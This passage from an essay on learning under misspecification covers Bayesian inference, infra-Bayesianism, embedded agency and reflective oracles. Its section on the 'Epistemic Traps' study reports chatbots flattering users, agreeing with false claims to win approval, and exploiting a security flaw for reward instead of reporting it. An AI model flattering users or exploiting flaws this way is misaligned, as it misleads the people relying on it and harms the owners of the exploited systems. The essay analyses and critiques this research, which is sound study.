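Most of the guarantees so far require the true hypothesis to be in the agent's class with positive weight. Learning theorists call such a problem realisable, and call the class misspecified when none of its members is true. Misspecification is the normal case, since the world is more complicated than any program an agent could run, and an agent that is part of the world cannot hold a complete description of it. The regret bound still holds, because it compares the agent only with the hypotheses in its class, but if those all predict badly, the agent may too. The bound also covers only log loss.

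In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed where the weights go in this situation. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, sketch the reason for a class of two hypotheses. With each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of their likelihoods. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution p, the average logarithm of this ratio approaches the difference between the two divergences. After t observations, therefore,

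odds of h₁ to h₂ ≈ prior odds · exp( t · [KL(p ‖ h₂) − KL(p ‖ h₁)] )

with the divergences in natural-log units. If h₁ is closer to p, the odds in its favour grow exponentially, whether or not h₁ is true.

Suppose the three-coin agent faces a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. The divergence from this coin is 0.395 bits for the 0.25 hypothesis, 0.029 for the fair coin and 0.078 for the 0.75 coin. The fair coin has the smallest divergence, so the agent becomes certain that the coin is fair. Reaching odds of a thousand to one for the fair coin over the 0.75 coin takes about 183 flips on average, compared with about 43 when the coin really is fair.

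The agent can also become certain for no good reason. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a class with only two coins, of bias 0.2 and 0.8. If the agent starts at even odds and the true bias is 0.6, the worse hypothesis (0.2) is still tied or ahead about one time in ten after 50 flips. If the coin is fair, the two hypotheses are equally wrong, and each surplus head or tail multiplies the odds for the hypothesis it favors by four. Heads and tails differ by ten or more in over a third of runs of 100 fair flips, and the agent then gives one of two equally bad hypotheses odds of at least a million to one.

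### Laplace's rule on two patterned coins

The next agent considers every bias between 0 and 1 and starts with a flat prior over them. After k heads in n flips, its forecast of heads is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

which is Laplace's rule of succession. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory post on infra-Bayesianism, tries the rule on two coins that follow fixed patterns. Both break the agent's assumption that the flips are independent given the bias.

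The first coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. The agent's forecasts run 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and so on, and settle at 1/2. The agent loses about 103 bits over the first 100 flips and never detects the obvious pattern. Still, its forecast matches the long-run share of heads, and no hypothesis in its class would have done much better.

The second coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, with each run twice as long as the one before.

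| Flips so far | Run just finished | Heads so far | Forecast of heads | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 tails | 1 | 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 4 heads | 5 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 8 tails | 5 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 1,023 | 512 tails | 341 | 0.33 | 1,024 heads |
| 2,047 | 1,024 heads | 1,365 | 0.67 | 2,048 tails |

The forecast swings between about 1/3 and 2/3, and it favours the wrong side for about the first third of every run. After 1,023 flips, for example, it takes another 341 heads to bring the forecast back up to 1/2. The runs double in length, so this period doubles too.

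The share of heads never converges, so the closest hypothesis keeps changing and Berk's result does not apply. The agent still grows more confident. After 1,023 flips, it is about 95% sure that the bias is within 0.03 of 1/3, and after another 1,024, it is about 95% sure that the bias is within 0.02 of 2/3.

Log loss does not reveal the problem. At the end of a long run, the agent has lost about 0.92 bits per flip, slightly less than on the alternating coin, and its regret against any fixed bias is small. But a forecaster who expected each flip to repeat the last would have made only ten mistakes in 2,047 flips, and anyone relying on the agent's confidence about the bias would be badly misled.

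### A regression that avoids the best hypothesis

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) show that Bayes' rule can also go wrong on less contrived data, in linear regression, a standard method that models a number as a weighted sum of input variables plus Gaussian noise. Their hypothesis class contained models with up to 50 inputs, and every model assumed that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

The data violated only that assumption. On average, half of the data points were "easy", meaning that every input and the target were zero. For the rest, the target was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with variance 1/20. The class therefore contained the correct weights. Its closest hypothesis had these weights and a noise variance of 1/40, the average of the variances for the two kinds of point.

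The easy points made Bayes' rule perform worse, even though they lie exactly where the correct weights predict. In a control experiment without them, with a noise variance of 1/40 at every point, it did very well. With them, it shifted probability to models with too many inputs. According to the longer 2014 report, its average squared error over roughly the first 100 data points was about three times that of the best hypothesis. It also underestimated its errors.

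Raising the limit from 50 inputs to 100 greatly delayed the recovery with the easy points but made no difference in the control experiment. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with no limit the agent might never recover. They have not proved this for regression, though Grünwald and John Langford had proved a similar failure in a more artificial classification problem. The general theorems that extend Berk's result to large classes require much stronger conditions than the theorems for classes that contain the truth, and at least one of those conditions fails here.

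This can happen even though the regret bound still holds, because a mixture can predict better than any of its members. Suppose a coin is fair, and an agent gives equal weight to biases of 0.25 and 0.75. Its forecast of 0.5 is exactly right, while either hypothesis alone would lose an extra 0.21 bits per flip. Similarly, in the regression, the mixture's predictive distribution was very narrow at the easy points and wider elsewhere, which matched the real noise better than any hypothesis with constant noise could.

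Grünwald and van Ommen call this effect hypercompression. By about the 90th data point, the mixture's log loss was so far below that of the best single hypothesis that such a lead would have had a probability of less than one in ten trillion if the model and prior had been right. For an individual hypothesis in the class, low log loss goes together with low squared error, but a mixture can have low log loss without low squared error, as it did here.

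### Learning more slowly

Their repair is a tempered update, which raises the likelihood to a power η that they call the learning rate. They show that for a small enough η, the tempered posterior equals the ordinary Bayesian posterior for a modified class that does contain the true distribution, so the usual convergence results apply. However, the agent learns more slowly, by a factor of about 1/η.

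The right η depends on the unknown truth, so their SafeBayes algorithm estimates it from the data.

1. It tries a grid of learning rates, from 1 down to 1/256 in these experiments.
2. For each rate it goes through the data in order, computing a tempered posterior from the points so far.
3. It scores that posterior on the next point by the average log loss of its individual hypotheses, weighted by the posterior.
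4. It picks the rate with the lowest total.

The third step prevents hypercompression. Suppose a fair coin lands heads, and the two hypotheses gave heads probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. An equal mixture of them loses 1 bit, but the average of their individual losses is 1.21 bits. This gap shrinks only when the posterior concentrates on hypotheses that make similar predictions. When the researchers chose η by the mixture's loss, as a Bayesian naturally would, they got values close to 1 and no improvement.

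SafeBayes did slightly worse than Bayes' rule in the control experiment but far better when the data included the easy points. It then needed about twice as many data points as in the control to reach the same accuracy, which is reasonable when half of them carry almost no information. Grünwald and van Ommen report that several standard ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation (scoring models on held-out data), also had severe problems with these data.

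Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause trouble. When they added some variation to the easy points, the same problems appeared on a smaller scale. They also cite a study of several real datasets on which SafeBayes clearly beat standard Bayes, but they say in their supplementary material that SafeBayes cannot solve some misspecification problems.

The coin with doubling runs is one case where tempering doesn't help. With learning rate η, Laplace's rule becomes (ηk + 1) / (ηn + 2), which still swings between 1/3 and 2/3. The agent gives each flip less weight but still treats the flips as independent.

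### When actions choose the data

For an agent that acts, the closest hypothesis can depend on what the agent does, because its actions determine which data it sees. Beliefs and behaviour then have to fit each other. Esponda and Pouzo call a policy a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief, meaning a set of weights on the hypotheses, that meets two conditions:

- The policy is optimal given the belief.
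- The belief puts all its weight on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence, averaged over actions according to how often the policy takes them.

The definition also covers several players, each with their own policy and belief. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the second condition requires the beliefs to be correct.

One example formalises a story told by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then sees a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from the same normal distribution, so feedback has no effect. But the instructor assumes that the second performance equals the first plus the effect of the feedback, plus noise. The instructor's hypothesis class has no hypothesis in which an unusually good or bad performance tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

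An instructor sees students improve after being criticised for poor performances and get worse after being praised for good ones. The hypothesis in the class closest to the truth is that criticism helps and praise harms. The instructor wants good second performances but incurs a penalty for lying, such as criticising an above-average performance. Suppose the penalty is twice the performance's distance from the average, with everything measured in standard deviations. In equilibrium, the instructor criticises every performance below about 0.88 above the average, which is 81% of them, and believes that criticism improves the next performance by 0.33 and that praise worsens it by 1.43. If the penalty is small enough, the instructor never praises anyone.

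The pessimistic AIXI agent stayed wrong because it never tried the other option. The instructor tries both kinds of feedback all the time and still doesn't learn, so more exploration would not help.

In other cases no single action is stable. Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, for revenues of 68 and 20, so the seller should always charge 2. The seller correctly assumes that demand has the form a − b × price, but only considers values of a from 33 to 40 and b from 3 to 3.5, which exclude the true values of 42 and 4.

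| Seller's behaviour | Closest hypothesis | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charges 2 | a = 40, b = 3 | 68 | 100 |
| Always charges 10 | any line through 2 sales at price 10 | 54 to 60 | 20 |
| Charges 2 in 35 out of 36 periods | a = 40, b = 10/3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A seller who always charges 2 forecasts sales at that price perfectly but expects a price of 10 to earn more. A seller who always charges 10 expects a price of 2 to earn more. Only the mixture in the last row is an equilibrium.

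Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under mild conditions on the class, every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium. They also prove that if agents learn by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. Their behaviour may never settle, and if there are several equilibria, the theorem does not determine which one the agents will reach.

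### Do language models get stuck like this?

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use this theory to explain why chatbots flatter users, make up facts and deceive. In their model of flattery, a user states a false belief, and the chatbot either agrees or corrects the user. The user approves of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H. The chatbot chooses responses to win approval, but under every hypothesis in its class, if agreement wins approval with probability θ, then correction wins it with probability 1 − θ. No hypothesis in the class describes users who tend to approve of both responses, or of neither.

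If the chatbot agrees in a share π of cases, the hypothesis with the lowest KL divergence is

θ* = π · p_S + (1 − π) · (1 − p_H)

and the chatbot prefers to agree whenever θ* is above 1/2. Suppose users approve of 60% of agreements and 90% of corrections. A chatbot that always agrees arrives at θ* = 0.6 and concludes that corrections would win approval only 40% of the time, so it carries on agreeing. It would have to correct users at least one time in five before θ* fell to 1/2. The table gives the theory's predictions for four cases.

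| Approval of agreement | Approval of correction | Chatbot with these hypotheses | Chatbot that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | Corrects | Corrects |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Sticks with either response | Corrects |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Switches back and forth | Corrects |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | Agrees | Agrees |

In this model, rewarding honesty more than flattery does not guarantee that the chatbot becomes honest. It reliably becomes honest only if users approve of more than half of its corrections and fewer than half of its agreements. Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to made-up facts, replacing agreement with fluency and correction with truth.

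They tested the predictions on six models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families. Each model responded to claims, such as that the earth is flat, by choosing "agree" or "correct", and was instructed to maximise a user satisfaction score of 0 or 1. They tried a ten-by-ten grid of approval rates. Each trial lasted 50 steps, and the model saw the results of its last ten choices in the prompt.

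The behaviour broadly matched the theory. When users mostly approved of corrections and disapproved of agreement, the median rate of flattery was close to zero in every model. When users mostly approved of agreement and disapproved of corrections, the models agreed nearly all the time. Results varied widely between runs when users mostly approved of both, and the models switched responses most often when users mostly disapproved of both.

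In a second experiment, the models chose between reporting a security flaw, for a certain reward of 10, and exploiting it, for 100 if they got away with it and −100 if they were caught. Exploiting has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. Models given a prompt that was optimistic about this risk exploited the flaw almost every time, even as the chance of being caught approached 100%. Models given a pessimistic prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk. With a third prompt, which allowed estimates from 10% to 60%, models exploited the flaw at intermediate rates that fell gradually as the risk rose.

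The evidence is too weak to support Xu and colleagues' claim that these results validate their theory and rule out models in which the agent understands its environment. In the first experiment they recorded only actions, and an agent with a correct hypothesis class could act in much the same way. Suppose an agent estimates the two approval rates separately, starts from 1/2 for each, always picks the response with the higher estimate, and remembers only the last ten steps. If its current response usually wins approval, the agent keeps choosing it, and its estimate for the other response stays at or returns to 1/2. If both responses usually fail, it keeps switching. This agent would show roughly the same four patterns, because it explores too little and forgets too fast. The experiment does count against the idea that the agent already knew both approval rates, but no agent could have known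 them at the start.

A better test would be to have the models forecast the approval rate of each response. If they treat agreement and correction as opposites, the two forecasts should add up to one, and a run of approved agreements should lower the forecast for corrections. The agent with separate estimates would show no such link.

The second experiment provides even less evidence about what models believe on their own, because the prompts supplied the beliefs. The optimistic prompt instructed the model to estimate the risk at less than 10% and to update rarely, "even after failures". The models followed such instructions, which greatly reduced their reward, but the experiment doesn't show that training gives them beliefs they can't revise.

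Xu and colleagues propose making agents safe by removing hypotheses, for example with a risk-assessing component that can never estimate the chance of being caught as lower than some threshold. This is deliberate misspecification. If the threshold is high enough, the agent behaves well whatever the real risk is. But the designer has to know what threshold is high enough for each decision, and the agent will also reject actions that are safe.

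### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism is the main proposal for replacing the Bayesian framework under misspecification. It came out of Vanessa Kosoy's research programme on the mathematical theory of AI alignment. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, rather than a single complete distribution, and the agent does not choose among the distributions in the set.

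Suppose every odd-numbered flip of a coin lands heads, and the even-numbered flips come from a process too complicated for the agent to represent. No complete hypothesis the agent can hold, meaning one that gives probabilities for every flip, is true. But the set of all distributions in which the odd-numbered flips land heads is easy to describe and contains the true distribution. An agent that uses this set as its hypothesis can bet confidently on the odd-numbered flips and decline to bet on the others.

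To make decisions, the agent gives each policy π the lowest expected payoff that any distribution in the credal set C allows, and picks the policy for which this is highest:

choose π to maximise min over p in C of E_p[payoff of π]

This rule resembles the maximin strategy that Abraham Wald defended, but it takes the worst case over the distributions in the credal set. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule maximises expected payoff.

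*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* motivates the change with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, A and B, and each answer is independently yes with probability 1/2. An agent called Omega asks a player one of the questions, and the player can bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega is good at predicting both the answers and the player's bets.

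Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bet cannot influence the answer. Whichever question Omega asks, one of the two answers has a probability of at least 1/2 under Bob's beliefs. Betting on it seems to be worth at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1, or 5 cents. Bob therefore always bets. But his bets on both questions would be right only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, Omega can ask a question that Bob will get wrong. His average result per round is

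1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475

so he loses 47.5 cents a round, on bets that he always considers favourable. He could avoid the loss by supposing that his bet affects the answer, but this would give him a false picture of how the world works.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, also thinks that each answer is equally likely to be yes or no and that her bet does not affect it, but she does not commit to a distribution over which question Omega will ask. Her credal set includes a distribution for every way Omega's choice could depend on the answers. Suppose she considers betting yes on both questions. One distribution in her set is the following.

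| Answer to A | Answer to B | Probability | Omega asks | Ingrid's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1/4 | A | +1.10 |
| Yes | No | 1/4 | B | −1 |
| No | Yes | 1/4 | A | −1 |
| No | No | 1/4 | B | −1 |

The average is again −0.475, and every other plan to bet on both questions does just as badly under some distribution in the set. Betting on only one is no better. If Ingrid bets yes on A and refuses B, Omega might ask A only when the answer is no, for an average loss of 50 cents. Refusing every bet guarantees zero, so she refuses. Although her hypothesis contains no model of how Omega predicts her, taking the worst case over the set protects her because it covers anything Omega could do by predicting her.

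Updating is more complicated than in the Bayesian case. If an agent applied Bayes' rule to every distribution in its credal set, the plan that seemed best before an observation could no longer seem best afterwards. The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by also tracking the utility the plan would have yielded if the observation had been different.

The main learning theorems bound the agent's regret against a more modest standard than before: the reward it could have guaranteed itself had it known from the start which credal set was true. In 2024 Kosoy proved such a bound for an agent that repeatedly chooses among options, where each option has its own credal set and an adversary picks a distribution from that set every round. In 2025 Alexander Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a broad class of repeated decisions, including reinforcement learning with finitely many states. The hypothesis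 class must still contain the true credal set, but this is much easier to satisfy than the requirement that it contain a complete description of the world. The 2025 results do not address how much computation the learning would take.

### Is it too pessimistic, or too impractical?

An agent that prepares for the worst may miss good opportunities. If Omega picked its questions at random, Bob would earn 5 cents a round, while Ingrid would refuse forever and earn nothing.

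The usual reply is that the agent is pessimistic only about what its hypothesis leaves open. Ingrid can also hold a second hypothesis, that Omega asks at random. She then takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages the results, weighted by how much credence she gives each hypothesis. Betting is worth 5 cents under the second hypothesis and −47.5 cents under the first, so she bets if the second has a weight above about 0.905. With enough evidence that Omega is harmless, she would start to bet.

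This answers the objection only in part. Ingrid's caution now depends on her prior weights and the width of her credal sets, both of which someone has to choose. Very wide sets make her refuse almost everything because they allow almost any outcome, while narrow ones may leave out the truth. If she refuses every bet, she also can't see how Omega treats players who accept, so she could miss a better reward forever, like the AIXI agent with a safe option. The regret bounds do not rule this out when a single mistake can be permanent.

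A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questions whether complexity is the problem, since a learner may be able to identify a hypothesis without being able to calculate what it predicts. For example, an unknown function might take any network of points and links and return either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another or the size of the largest group with no links among them. Both are very hard to calculate for large networks. But a learner that can choose its own examples can identify the function from a single network in which every point is linked to every other. If that network has 100 points, the first function gives 100 and the second gives 1.

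The reply in the same discussion is that such cases are rare outside contrived examples. Avoiding misspecification in practice would require a class that people can specify, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the real universe, which the reply describes as extremely implausible. This is a good argument that misspecification will persist, but it does not show that credal sets are the best way to handle it. A worst case over a large set of distributions is also hard to compute, so the new framework does not remove the practical difficulty of the old one.

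*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* suggests how an AI system might manage without any of these methods. With enough computing power, a learner's hypothesis class could include an accurate model of a human mind, even if it included no such model of the whole world. An algorithm that works only in realisable settings could then learn to imitate people, and so acquire their ways of reasoning about a world that neither people nor the algorithm can fully describe. Kosoy expects that such a system could come close to human ability but would be hard to scale far beyond it.

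## Can the agent be part of the world it models?

AIXI and most other formal agents stand outside the environments they model. The environment receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, but it cannot alter the agent itself. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare such an agent to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He can hold in his head the whole game and every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Their second character, Emmy, is playing real life. Her brain is made of the same material as everything around it, so the world can damage it and she can alter it. The world may also contain copies of her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded.

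### A model that has to fit inside the world

Emmy is smaller than the world that contains her, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of all of it. If her memory holds n bits, it has 2ⁿ possible states. If she needs to track n + 1 bits of the rest of the world, there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ possibilities, and some of them must share a memory state. Bayesian reasoning starts with a large collection of possible worlds and rules some out, but Emmy may be unable to store even one that is correct.

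This count still allows short descriptions. A short program might generate a universe from simple laws, and Emmy could write that program down. But to find out what it predicts, she would have to run it, including every step of her own thinking. Unless she found a shortcut, the prediction would come too late to use. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* therefore states the limit, which it calls irreflexivity, in terms of computation: an agent's hypotheses cannot be more computationally complex than the agent.

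One objection is that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis without being able to simulate it, as in the earlier example of two hard-to-calculate functions on networks. The commenter who proposed that example concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the whole class, not on how hard its members are to evaluate. One reply is that such classes are contrived. Another is that a learner that knows which function it faces still can't calculate the answer for a large new network, and an agent needs such answers to plan. Infra-Bayesianism and logical induction respond to this limit by allowing hypotheses and traders, respectively, that cover only part of what the agent is uncertain about.

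*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) builds the size limit into the definition of an agent. The environment is an unbounded computer that follows the same local rule everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any program. An agent is a machine that occupies a finite patch of the environment, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent.

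Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such a machine is equivalent to an ordinary agent with observations and actions if outside cells can affect its internal state only through its inputs. The dualistic picture can therefore be accurate for an embedded agent. It fails if, for example, a pattern moving across the grid overwrites part of the machine's memory. Lewandowski and colleagues also define a goal, interactivity, which favours behaviour that grows more complex but stays predictable from the agent's past. An agent that stops learning does worse by this measure, whatever its capacity, although other goals might not require endless learning.

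### Two agents that model each other

Irreflexivity also limits what agents can know about one another. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out that Omega and Bob cannot both model each other perfectly. Bob's model of Omega would have to include Omega's model of Bob, so Bob would have a perfect model of himself, which irreflexivity rules out.

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game, see each other's moves, update by Bayes' rule and always choose the best response to their forecasts. They proved that if every player gives positive weight to how the others actually play, known as having a grain of truth, their behaviour eventually gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. The grain of truth condition is hard to meet because how the players actually play depends on their hypotheses about each other.

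Suppose two friends' phone call cuts out at noon every day. Each can call back or wait, and they reconnect only if one calls and the other waits. Each assumes that the other calls back with some fixed but unknown probability and starts with a flat prior over it, so their forecasts follow Laplace's rule. Each calls back unless they forecast a more than 50% chance that the other will.

| Day | The other's calls so far | Forecast that the other calls | What both do |
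|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.50 | Call |
| 2 | 1 in 1 day | 0.67 | Wait |
| 3 | 1 in 2 days | 0.50 | Call |
| 4 | 2 in 3 days | 0.60 | Wait |
| 5 | 2 in 4 days | 0.50 | Call |

The friends never reconnect, although each expects to succeed with probability at least 1/2 every day. A prior that leans slightly towards "waits" removes the ties but still leads to the same alternation.

Adding the missing hypothesis does not help. Suppose each friend gives a weight of 0.1 to the hypothesis that the other calls on odd days and waits on even ones. Each then forecasts a 0.55 probability that the other will call on day 1, so both wait, which refutes the new hypothesis. After that they both make the same choices: call, call, wait, call, wait and so on. They still never reconnect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the general problem. Adding one agent's policy to the other's hypothesis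 class changes the other's forecasts and therefore its policy, which may then fall outside the first agent's class. A solution needs a class that already contains the best responses of agents that use it.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 that this conflict is hard to avoid. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, summarises the result as a contradiction that arises if players must both keep a grain of truth and respond optimally after every possible history, including those that never occur.

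AIXI has the same problem in an extreme form. Its class contains only environments that a program can approximate from below. No program can approximate AIXI's own choices this way, because AIXI has to average over all of these environments and then plan. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore outside the first one's class, and the theorems about convergence to the truth do not apply.

### How reflective oracles close the loop

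In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles, which make such a self-contained class possible, and Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein developed the solution in 2016. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can, such as whether a given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle that answers such questions about ordinary programs cannot answer them about programs that consult it, so those programs need a stronger oracle, and so on without end. A reflective oracle avoids this regress because it answers questions about programs that consult it.

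1. The programs can flip coins and query the oracle. A query specifies a program, an input and a threshold p, and asks whether the program prints 1 on that input with probability greater than p.
2. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.
3. A program can use repeated queries to find the probability that another program prints 1. It starts with a threshold of 1/2, then tries 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and continues in this way. Ten queries narrow the probability to a range of about 0.001.
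4. A program can therefore approximate the forecasts of all the programs in the class, combine them in a Bayesian mixture, and plan against that mixture. This agent is itself a program that consults the oracle. Its class therefore includes environments that contain other agents like it.

The random answers in step 2 prevent contradictions. Suppose both friends run the same program, which queries the oracle about whether the program itself calls with probability greater than 1/2, and then calls only if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never call, and if it always answered no, the program would always call, so either answer would be false. The oracle can be consistent only by answering yes and no with equal probability, which makes the program call with probability 1/2. The friends then reconnect on half of all days, and neither could do better by changing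 only their own behaviour.

Some programs run forever without printing anything. The oracle may divide their missing probability arbitrarily between the outputs 0 and 1, which affects the mixture's forecasts. Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, that leaves the missing probability out. Its oracle answers questions about the forecasts of the mixture itself, which averages over programs that consult the oracle. They prove that at least one such oracle exists for every suitable prior. However, all agents that use the oracle must share a prior, and each agent can make only a limited number of queries per action, so it can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

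Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that at least one is limit-computable, like the forecasts of Solomonoff induction. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note that this is a better result than anyone has shown for exact AIXI. They consider the reflective version of AIXI excellent and perhaps underappreciated, but seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computation. Reflective oracles let equally powerful agents model one another, but they don't help Emmy, who is smaller than the world she is trying to model.

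A grain of truth also does not guarantee good play. In repeated games with known payoffs and visible moves, it leads to approximate Nash equilibria. When agents must also learn the rewards, or see only part of what happens, it guarantees only that each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs and that its observations do not contradict those beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic policies in any environment satisfies these conditions for some set of beliefs. For example, each agent might believe that any departure from its policy leads to disaster, as AIXI does with a dogmatic prior.

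### Solomonoff induction over actions and observations

A more direct way to embed AIXI is to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole history, including the agent's actions, and let the agent plan with the resulting forecasts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. Its hypotheses predict actions as well as observations, so each action shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave it higher probability. Researchers had usually assumed this design fails, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail.

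Wyeth and Hutter test it on a simple environment that returns the agent's latest action, 0 or 1, as its next reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule. If the rule takes 10 bits to specify, AIXI's forecasts have a total log loss of at most about 10 bits, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter adapt an earlier theorem about predicting selected bits to show that the joint mixture's total loss on the rewards is infinite for some sequences of actions. The regret bound on the whole history still holds, as in the example of the sunrise and the black box, so the mixture must be predicting the actions better than chance.

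Solomonoff forecasts need not sum to one, and rescaling them at every step so that they do is a partial remedy. The agent then eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment that keeps producing output, even if an adversary picks the actions. It is not known whether this extends to environments with randomness, but Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

The negative result also assumes a worst case in which an adversary chooses the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter make this assumption because Joint AIXI is not in its own hypothesis class, which makes useful guarantees about its actions hard to find. In practice the agent would choose its own actions and might never produce one of the harmful sequences, so the proof removes a guarantee without showing that the agent would fail. With a reflective oracle this worst case does not arise, because the agent's actions come from a program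 in the class.

### Predicting one's own actions

Meulemans and colleagues combine joint forecasts with these oracles. Their hypotheses are whole universes, each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as to its percepts (the observations and rewards it receives). After a history h, an action a and a percept e, the weight of a universe λ becomes

w(λ | h, a, e) ∝ w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) · λ(e | h, a)

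An agent whose hypotheses cover only its environment would leave out the middle factor. With that factor included, the mixture predicts the agent's next action as well as the world's response. If the hypothesis class contains the true universe, including the agent's actual policy, both predictions converge to the truth with probability one.

Self-prediction makes it harder to compare actions. If an agent is certain that it will turn left, its forecast of what follows a right turn is undefined, because the forecast is conditional on an event of probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues require the mixture to give every finite history a positive probability. Including one completely random universe in the class is enough to achieve this. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the forecasts may still be unreasonable. An agent might be confident that it always turns left, and believe that it would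 turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects a right turn to go badly, so it keeps turning left.

An agent that relies on logical proof can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10, wants as much money as possible, and knows its own source code. It looks for a proof of this sentence: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If it finds one, it takes the $5. Now suppose a proof exists. The agent takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, any sentence with this property is provable. With enough time the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, and further thought does not correct the mistake. One remedy is to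 try every action occasionally, as AIQI does, so that experience can correct such beliefs if similar choices recur.

A self-model can also replace some planning. In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which uses one mixture to predict its environment and another to predict its own actions. It looks only one step ahead, choosing the action that would be best if it afterwards behaved as its self-model predicts. Once the self-model has learned to predict these one-step choices, looking one step ahead amounts to planning two steps ahead, and the depth keeps growing in this way. Catt and colleagues proved that this leads to full planning under a condition they expected to hold for all reasonable hypothesis classes. Meulemans and colleagues found a counterexample to that expectation. For some choices of universal machine, an agent that looks any fixed number of steps ahead may never reach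 the policy that is best by its own beliefs. The problem disappears if the agent looks further and further ahead over time.

### When the other player may be a copy

Embedded agents also differ from ordinary ones in how they choose actions. In Meulemans and colleagues' model, the agent uses evidential decision theory, which evaluates each action by what the agent should expect given that it takes that action. Under causal decision theory, the agent would instead treat the action as an intervention and leave the weights on its hypotheses unchanged until it observed the result.

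In the example of the prize and the frog, the predictor mistakenly counted its own actions as evidence and became certain that the prize was in whichever box it opened. Its hypotheses included only universes in which the chooser knew where the prize was, so they left out the true universe, in which the chooser did not know. An embedded agent whose hypothesis class includes the true universe would come to forecast accurately over repeated rounds.

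Whether an action carries information depends on the prior. If every universe gives each history a positive probability, it splits into a policy π and an environment ν. The prior is decoupled if w(π, ν) = w(π) · w(ν) for every pair, and coupled otherwise. With a decoupled prior, the agent behaves exactly like one whose hypotheses concern only the environment. Meulemans and colleagues measure the coupling of a pair by

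log( w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) )

Suppose the environment is another player, each player follows one of two equally likely policies, and the agent gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the other player is a copy of itself. Each matching pair of policies then has weight 3/8 instead of 1/4, a coupling of 0.58 bits, and each mismatched pair has weight 1/8, a coupling of −1 bit. The bound on regret falls from 2 bits to 1.42 bits if the policies match and rises to 3 bits if they do not.

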